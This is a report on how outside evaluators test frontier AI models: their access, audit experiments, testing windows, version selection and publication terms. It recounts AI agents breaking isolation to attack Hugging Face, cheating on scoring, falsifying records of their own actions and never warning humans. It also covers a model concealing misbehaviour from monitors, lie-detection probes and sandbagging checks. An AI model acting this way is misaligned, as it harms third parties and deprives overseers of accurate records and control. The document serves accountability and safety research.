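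Internal documents let evaluators check whether a company's public account matches what it knows. The weakest form of this access is an assurance from the company, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Anthropic went much further in 2025, when it gave METR an unredacted version of its report on sabotage risk and a draft critique by Anthropic staff. METR also received sample data from earlier tests, so it could compare the company's conclusions with some of the underlying evidence. METR again received non-public materials when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026).

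Logs help investigators reconstruct what a model did outside a planned test, such as during an incident. Staff can explain how the company collected the logs and what might be missing. Evaluators can also work inside a company to test its internal defences. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its systems for monitoring AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both teams found new vulnerabilities. For full audits, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have access to governance records and information about how a company allocates its computing power.

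### A common scale for access

Researchers sometimes define access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count chain-of-thought access as black-box, whereas others call it grey-box. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. A company that says it granted "grey-box access" therefore tells readers little unless it lists what the evaluators could do.

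Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that describe access to the model and to information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies, chain of thought, checkpoints, and versions without safety training or filters | Basic facts about training data and internal tests, and more detail on safeguards | Minor updates or low-risk models |
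| AL2 | Also token probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Also test methods and settings used in deployment | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Also detailed training data, full internal reports and transcripts | Very large jumps in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

Gradients measure how a small change inside the model would affect its output. The access levels are Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, so most evidence for those methods comes from open models.

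Charnock and colleagues also warn that one form of access usually cannot substitute for another. An evaluator with the complete training data but only black-box access to the model would still struggle to find some backdoors, and internal documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them. But they accept that more of one form of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples, and so can do more in a short testing period.

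### How much access does an audit need?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested such trades experimentally. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to perform an audit task. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters it had, which was their measure of computing power.

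| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to another input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | From the prediction alone to all hidden layers | From the prediction alone to all hidden layers | From the reply text, through token probabilities, to hidden layers at several depths |
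| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The deepest access in the experiment was to the activations of a model's hidden layers, which are the stages of computation between its input and its output.

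#### Fairness

Data and computing power mattered most in the fairness task. The probe had to estimate the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them has little need to look inside the model.

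#### Manipulation

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's response with its response to a similar input. Goyal and colleagues measured how well a probe separated manipulated responses from honest ones using AUROC, a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how much data it had.

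Deeper access improved the results. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe could see the raw number behind the prediction, and by another 0.06 when it could also see the hidden layer nearest the output. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it preserved details of the input that later layers had lost. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely did.

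#### Lies

In the lie-detection task, giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and 0.06 with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with the full 3,000 transcripts.

The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma using the reply text alone. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. A rule requiring the same access for every model could therefore give auditors too little for some models and more than they need for others.

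The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. In one new setting, where a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the scores for two of the language models fell to roughly chance. More transcripts often made performance on new lies worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned details specific to the training examples, such as signs that someone had instructed the model to lie. Real auditors would face the same difficulty because they cannot know in advance how a model might deceive them.

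#### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can be "fungible", meaning that an auditor can sometimes replace one with another and get an equally good result. For Mistral's model, more transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers, but on average they fell slightly short. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.92.

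Auditors and companies can use these results to negotiate access. A company that refuses to share its weights might agree to provide activations from one layer or to raise a cap on queries. But the alternative helps only if it gives the auditor the necessary information. In the manipulation task, no amount of additional data helped an auditor who saw only predictions, which supports Charnock and colleagues' warning about substitution.

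The experiment is a weak guide to the exact exchange rates between resources for frontier models. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers trained on artificial data with five input features. The third used large language models, but the lies came from a benchmark in which the models were instructed to deceive. The published charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so the results look somewhat better than a typical run. However, a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

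Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to weights, training data, documents or logs. They cite a 2025 exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked several teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not. But Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which white-box methods detected deception only slightly better than black-box ones.

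### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the hacking was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. A promise to let outsiders test models before public release would not have covered the prototype.

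#### The terms

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could address seven agreed questions:

- which models took part
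- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how the agents reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the hacking test itself contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the agents continued to compromise its own systems after that.

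The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that although the investigators could read what the agents had done and thought, they could not rerun the model under different conditions to see what would have stopped it. In a proposal published the day before the agreement, METR had called for investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

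OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the published version, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

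#### How the evidence grew

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and first provided about 80 transcripts of agents' activity. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of the agents' message board. OpenAI then invited them back for another two days.

During the second visit, METR checked how complete the transcripts were. It took a random sample of messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then arranged a third visit and provided many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time, METR could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the transcripts, although some transcripts were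 still incomplete.

The investigators learned only during the third visit, with the additional data, that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case it found was small. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would probably not have included this finding.

#### What the investigators found

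About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and looked for ways to cheat. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's initial account as a break-in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. It found a few agents that briefly considered warning a human, but none that did.

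The investigators could not read all of this material, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free access from OpenAI. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule that out.

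METR praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders during its own investigation, and for answering questions and sharing more data on request. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies would not agree to it.

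Both assessments have merit. OpenAI shared much more than it had agreed to, and the findings were often unflattering. But the investigators got the additional data because OpenAI chose to provide it, and they could not examine whether the company's safeguards had been adequate, which matters to the public at least as much as what the agents wrote to each other.

### Why companies restrict access, and how they could share more

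An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass one developer's trade secrets to a competitor. Some access is also dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a model with its safeguards off to carry out a cyberattack, and that a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help criminals get around the filter.

Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information, but a similar theft could be much more serious if an evaluator held a copy of a frontier model's weights.

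Providing access also takes staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, prepare data and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies use standard terms, so that they do not have to negotiate every evaluation from scratch, and appoint one person to coordinate access.

Evaluators can do much of their work without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor could run white-box tests while the weights stay on the company's servers. The auditor could develop the tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Some risk would remain because some combinations of internal measurements could allow an auditor to reconstruct parts of the weights.

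For the most sensitive work, auditors could visit a secure room at the company. The company could ban outside devices, record what the auditors do and limit each person to the information they need. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency sending inspectors to nuclear facilities around the world. Visiting costs more than remote access, but gives auditors more freedom in choosing their tests. The Hugging Face investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, which shows that companies can arrange such visits at short notice.

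Privacy-preserving tests could protect both companies and evaluators. An evaluator could test a company's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, without either side seeing the other's secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove mathematically that a model had achieved a certain result without revealing the model. These methods could also stop a company from learning the test questions and training its model to pass them. But Charnock and colleagues write that the methods probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can use them reliably on large models.

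Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. The errors in the Hugging Face analysis are a reason for caution, especially since an auditor who saw only the summary could not check it against the original.

Legal protections can reduce some of the remaining risk. Financial auditors routinely see confidential information under contracts and professional rules that punish leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make AI auditors no more likely to leak than a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. They are less sure that companies could hold outside auditors to such rules without new laws.

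These measures weaken the case for refusing deep access altogether, but a company may still have a good reason to refuse a particular request. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a process in which a company could object to a request and have someone adjudicate the dispute. Under most current agreements, the company can decline without any such review.

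## Which version is tested, and when

Evaluators can test only the version of a model that the company gives them, and companies keep changing their models until release and often afterwards. A company that chooses the version and the date can influence the result even if it shares everything else the evaluators ask for.

### Why a result applies to one version

An AI product combines a trained model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the company to the model), filters that block some requests and replies, tools such as a web browser, and a limit on how much the model can reason before it answers. Changing the prompt, filters, tools or limit can change what the product does, even if the model's weights stay the same. The weights also change if the company trains the model further.

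METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, shows how much a test result can depend on the software around the model. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the length of the tasks that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The two sets of tasks differed slightly, but METR expected the results to be reasonably comparable. METR also allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt. Performance improved little beyond 5 million, but a tester who allowed far fewer tokens could have underestimated the model.

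A company can also change a model after release and keep the same name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 and published new material on their capabilities and safeguards. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so its results may not describe the model people used that autumn. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

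### Snapshots, release candidates and products

Evaluators may receive an early snapshot, a release candidate (the version the company expects to release), a safeguards-off version or the finished product.

| Version | What a test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | Dangerous abilities or behaviour, while the company can still change the training | How the model will behave after more training |
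| Release candidate | What the nearly final model does | The effect of later fixes, or of tools and filters that the company has not yet added |
| Safeguards-off version | What a thief, or a user who defeated the safeguards, could do with the model | How well the safeguards work |
| Deployed product | What users can do with the model, tools and filters together | What the model could do without its safeguards |

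A bad result from an early snapshot is often more informative than a good one. If a half-trained model can already help someone make a weapon, the finished model probably can too, unless the company removes the ability. If the snapshot can't help, the finished model may still be able to. When a test measures refusals, a bad result can be less informative than a good one, because companies often do much of their safety training late and an early snapshot might comply with requests that the released model would refuse. Early tests are still useful as warnings, as when Apollo Research advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

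Companies have given evaluators different combinations of these versions. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had both the final checkpoint and the version without guardrails. Comparing versions with and without safeguards works best if both come from the same point in training. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the extra training.

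Companies' own tests can mix versions as well. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was holding back on dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic sampled transcripts from several versions, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Sampling several snapshots covers more of the training run, but readers need to know which results came from the released model.

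### Choosing the best of ten

A company with several snapshots can test them all and publish only the best result. If the snapshots' scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 3, the expected best score is about 84.6.

| Snapshots tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
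| 1 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 83.5 |
| 10 | 84.6 |
| 27 | 86.0 |

If the snapshots are equally good, the extra 4.6 points are luck, and the chosen snapshot's expected score on a fresh test is 80. If the differences are real, the chosen snapshot is better at the test. Usually both luck and real differences contribute. If chance accounts for half the variance, the chosen snapshot's true level would on average be about 82.3. Snapshots from the same training run also tend to resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller than for independent scores.

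A company would prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose its policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 76 or more. One snapshot chosen at random has about a 9% chance of scoring below 76, but the chance that at least one of ten does is about 62%. An evaluator who received only the low-scoring snapshot could test it flawlessly and still give the public the wrong impression of the others.

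The best-documented case of this kind of selection concerns performance rankings, not safety tests. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March.

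Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. They instead submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap, but a company could still have gained four places by publishing the higher score. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers acknowledged that they had a stake in the criticism because Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

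They also noted that the version on the leaderboard might not match the public one. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation and differed from the model people could download.

Developers have good reasons to test several candidates, since one may be better at coding and another at conversation, and they have to choose one to release. None of this is evidence that a company has chosen snapshots to get a reassuring safety result. The bias arises when a company uses the same score both to choose a snapshot and to describe it. Retesting the chosen snapshot on new questions removes the part of the advantage that came from luck. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once. Publishing every result would help with safety tests too, because readers cannot judge the best of several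 scores without knowing how many there were.

### How long evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Later that year, some testing periods at Anthropic were equally short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research, and some of it was checked by hand.

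| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks according to METR, 15 days according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
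| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier, so the table does not show a steady decline. The models in the table may be unrepresentative, because many companies never disclosed how long outsiders had to test their models.

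Most of the periods are well below the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends for most evaluations of systemic risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. GPT-5 came closest, since METR first received access four weeks before its release.

The executive order of June 2026 lets US government testers have a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with "other trusted partners". Thirty days usually include at least 20 business days, so a company that offered the full period could match the European recommendation. But Tech Times points out that 30 days is the maximum. A company can offer less, and it can release the model before the testers have finished.

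### What short windows cost

Evaluators usually need time to learn how to get the best performance from a new model. They may have to adjust the scaffold, write new tasks and read failed attempts to see whether the model or the test caused the failure. When METR reviewed failures by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them increased its estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and METR staff had to read them to establish that 14 were cheating. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the estimate by about an hour.

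Some questions need new experiments, and a short testing window may not leave enough time for them. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that the necessary experiments would take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

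Short windows also leave little time to test a model again after a change. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly a two-week evaluation can shrink:

- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **7 November:** It received another checkpoint.
- **11 November:** It learned that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- **12 November:** It learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally run the tests again.
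- **14 November:** It sent OpenAI a draft report.

The notice about the bug came only two days before METR sent the draft, and METR collected nearly all the results in its report after that notice. It published the report on 19 November, so it may have continued testing after the 14th. If the notice had come a few days later, METR might have had to choose between publishing doubtful results and publishing none before the release.

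A short test can be enough if the new model closely resembles one that evaluators have already studied. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 partly because the results fitted a several-year trend. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that training had not suppressed the relevant abilities, without verifying them independently. Evaluators with less time have to depend more on such assurances.

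### Testing after people have started using the model

Even a long test before public release may come after a company's own staff have started using the model. When METR forecast how capable OpenAI's models might become, it assumed that OpenAI could have been using a model as good as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max internally 60 days before releasing it. METR chose that figure before OpenAI had shared any information on the subject. METR first got access to the model 15 days before its report came out, so if that assumption was right, internal use began well before METR's access.

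A test tied to a release date is also poorly suited to some internal risks. METR wrote that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. This reassured METR about the monitoring, but it worried that later models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to avoid detection. METR thought evaluators could not check this in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR also runs periodic assessments of whole companies that are not tied to releases. These began with the Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, and the second ran from August to October.

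Public documentation sometimes comes even later. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but outside testers continued working on it until late June, so the system card describing their work must have come out at least six weeks after the launch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, and METR's report on it came out in April. A company may have had the findings when it decided to release the model, but customers had to decide whether to use the model without them.

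OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 on the day of its launch, 26 June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the launch began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. General release followed on 9 July. A preview like this gives evaluators and the company about two more weeks to find problems before most people can use the model, although the partners are already exposed to those problems.

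A system card can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a dated log of corrections. On launch day, Anthropic corrected a statement about which questions from a reasoning benchmark it had used in training. Readers can use such a log to check whether a conclusion they relied on has changed.

### The US request to test models before Britain

In September 2026 a dispute between governments affected who could test models before release. Drawing on the Financial Times, Ticong (2026) reported on 10 September in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that this had concerned British officials. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give more domestic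 and international partners access.

Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

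A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before Politico's report. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI. METR, a private American organisation, did evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release, but the British government reportedly lacked that access.

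One argument for letting the US test first is security. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the US government may want to repair its own systems before anyone abroad can use the model, especially with its safeguards off. The effect on Britain depends on how long the US tests take. If US testers finished early, UK AISI could still test the model before release. But if they took the full 30 days allowed by the June order and UK AISI then took eight days, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5, the company would have to wait more than five weeks. A company in a hurry would probably skip the UK test.

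On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so US developers could again give UK AISI early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He also writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, whereas the earlier reports describe a request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI never had a legal right to the models, so it lost and regained access through decisions made in the US.

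### Rules that would fix versions and dates

#### Identifying the version

A company could identify the tested version with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights would produce a different code, and nobody could practically reconstruct the weights from it. The company could give evaluators hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and settings. An auditor could later hash the company's files and check whether the codes matched.

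However, a matching file does not prove that the company is using that file to answer customers. The auditor would also have to inspect the servers, or rely on secure hardware that can certify which program it is running. A hash also cannot distinguish an important change from a trivial one. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely but may barely affect the model's behaviour.

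Evaluators could partly check whether the public version behaves like the tested one by asking both the same questions. If the rate of safe replies had fallen from 95% to 90%, they would need about 430 independent questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This comparison would not require access to the company's files, but it could miss a rare and dangerous change.

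#### Minimum windows

A rule could require at least 20 business days for testing, but it would have to specify when they begin. If the period began with the first snapshot, a company could replace the model on the nineteenth day. If it restarted after every change, companies would have a reason not to fix problems that evaluators found. As a compromise, the rule could give evaluators most of the time with a late snapshot, then guarantee a shorter period with the release candidate. Urgent security repairs would need an exception, with a test soon afterwards.

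Companies would object that four weeks is a long delay when competitors release new models every few months. They could shorten the delay by letting evaluators start before training ends. A minimum window would also strain evaluators, who may lack the staff to examine every new model for a month. It would therefore make sense to reserve the longest windows for large jumps in capability and deployments with much higher stakes.

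#### Triggers for retesting

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the conditions under which they are valid, and that they expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They recommend new reviews after major changes or serious incidents, automated monitoring of changes in a model's behaviour and settings, and periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance.

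METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already had conditions of this kind. Its conclusion covered six months of further development, provided there was no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or especially large increase in computing power. METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5 had instead covered later models if they improved on GPT-5 no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. METR noted that such a limit is circular, since someone would have to measure a new model's capabilities to know whether the old conclusion covered it. It now prefers conditions based on inputs, such as elapsed time or the computing power used in training.

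The same reasoning suggests triggers that a company or an auditor can check without first running the full evaluation:

- the company trains the model further, beyond a set amount of computing power
- it gives the model new tools, wider access or a much larger reasoning budget
- it removes or weakens a safeguard
- the model is involved in a serious incident
- a set period has passed since the last test

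A company may edit a system prompt many times a month, so requiring a full evaluation after every edit would be unworkable. An automated set of questions could check small changes, and evaluators could return when the model's answers shifted or the company made a larger change. The company should not be able to choose the questions or see them all in advance, because it could then train the model to answer them well.

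## Who decides what evaluators may publish

An evaluator can need the company's permission to publish its findings even if it had enough time to test the right version of the model. They usually sign a confidentiality agreement before the work starts, and its terms affect how much of the results the public sees.

### From the evaluator's notes to the public

A finding can shrink or disappear at any of five stages.

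| Stage | What the public can lose | Can a reader tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Whole topics, or the fact that an evaluation took place | Only if someone publishes the terms |
| Private report | Claims that the evaluator decides not to press | Only if the evaluator admits it |
| Company review | Criticism that the company disputes | Only if the evaluator describes the changes |
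| Redaction | Evidence, and sometimes the reasoning that depends on it | Yes, if the evaluator marks the gap |
| Publication | Any finding that the company leaves out of its own summary | Rarely, unless the evaluator also publishes a report |

METR limits information about unreleased models, including when it will test them and who made them, to the researchers directly involved. This helps prevent leaks, but if a company cancelled an evaluation halfway through, before anyone had written a report, the public might never learn that it had begun.

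The evaluator writes a private report, often hoping to work with the company again. METR left some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report and tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, which readers know only because METR disclosed it.

Company review can improve an evaluator's report because staff can correct mistakes. But the company can also revise its own work in response, so that readers no longer see the original problem. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence but found that the report did not adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of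 the original and another of the anticipated changes, explained how they differed, and recommended that people read the first.

When the company writes the public account itself, as in a system card, it chooses which findings to include and how to word them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a factor above two was plausible. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR, which had read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

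### The dispute over publication rights

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom in September 2026, but Reuters reported on 13 October that the companies had negotiated for significant control over publication, citing two people familiar with the talks.

According to one of the sources, the parties discussed having company staff watch embedded evaluators at work to keep them from taking secrets to a rival. They also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban could reduce leaks without restricting what evaluators can report, but it would make it harder for them to compare companies.

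A third person, familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that a trade secret can lead to arguments and redactions when it is also evidence about a model's risk. For example, details of how a company trains a model could help a competitor copy it, but also help an evaluator predict how dangerous the next model will be.

Until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). One source said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position.

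Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. This probably applies to Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September. A new firm may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could point those out without a right of approval, which also lets it block accurate reports.

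OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Its June agreement with METR for GPT-5.6 Sol did require approval, so either OpenAI has since changed its position, or it does not count that as approving the whole report.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were receiving access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company could still require some redactions. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under similar terms. METR controlled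 its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

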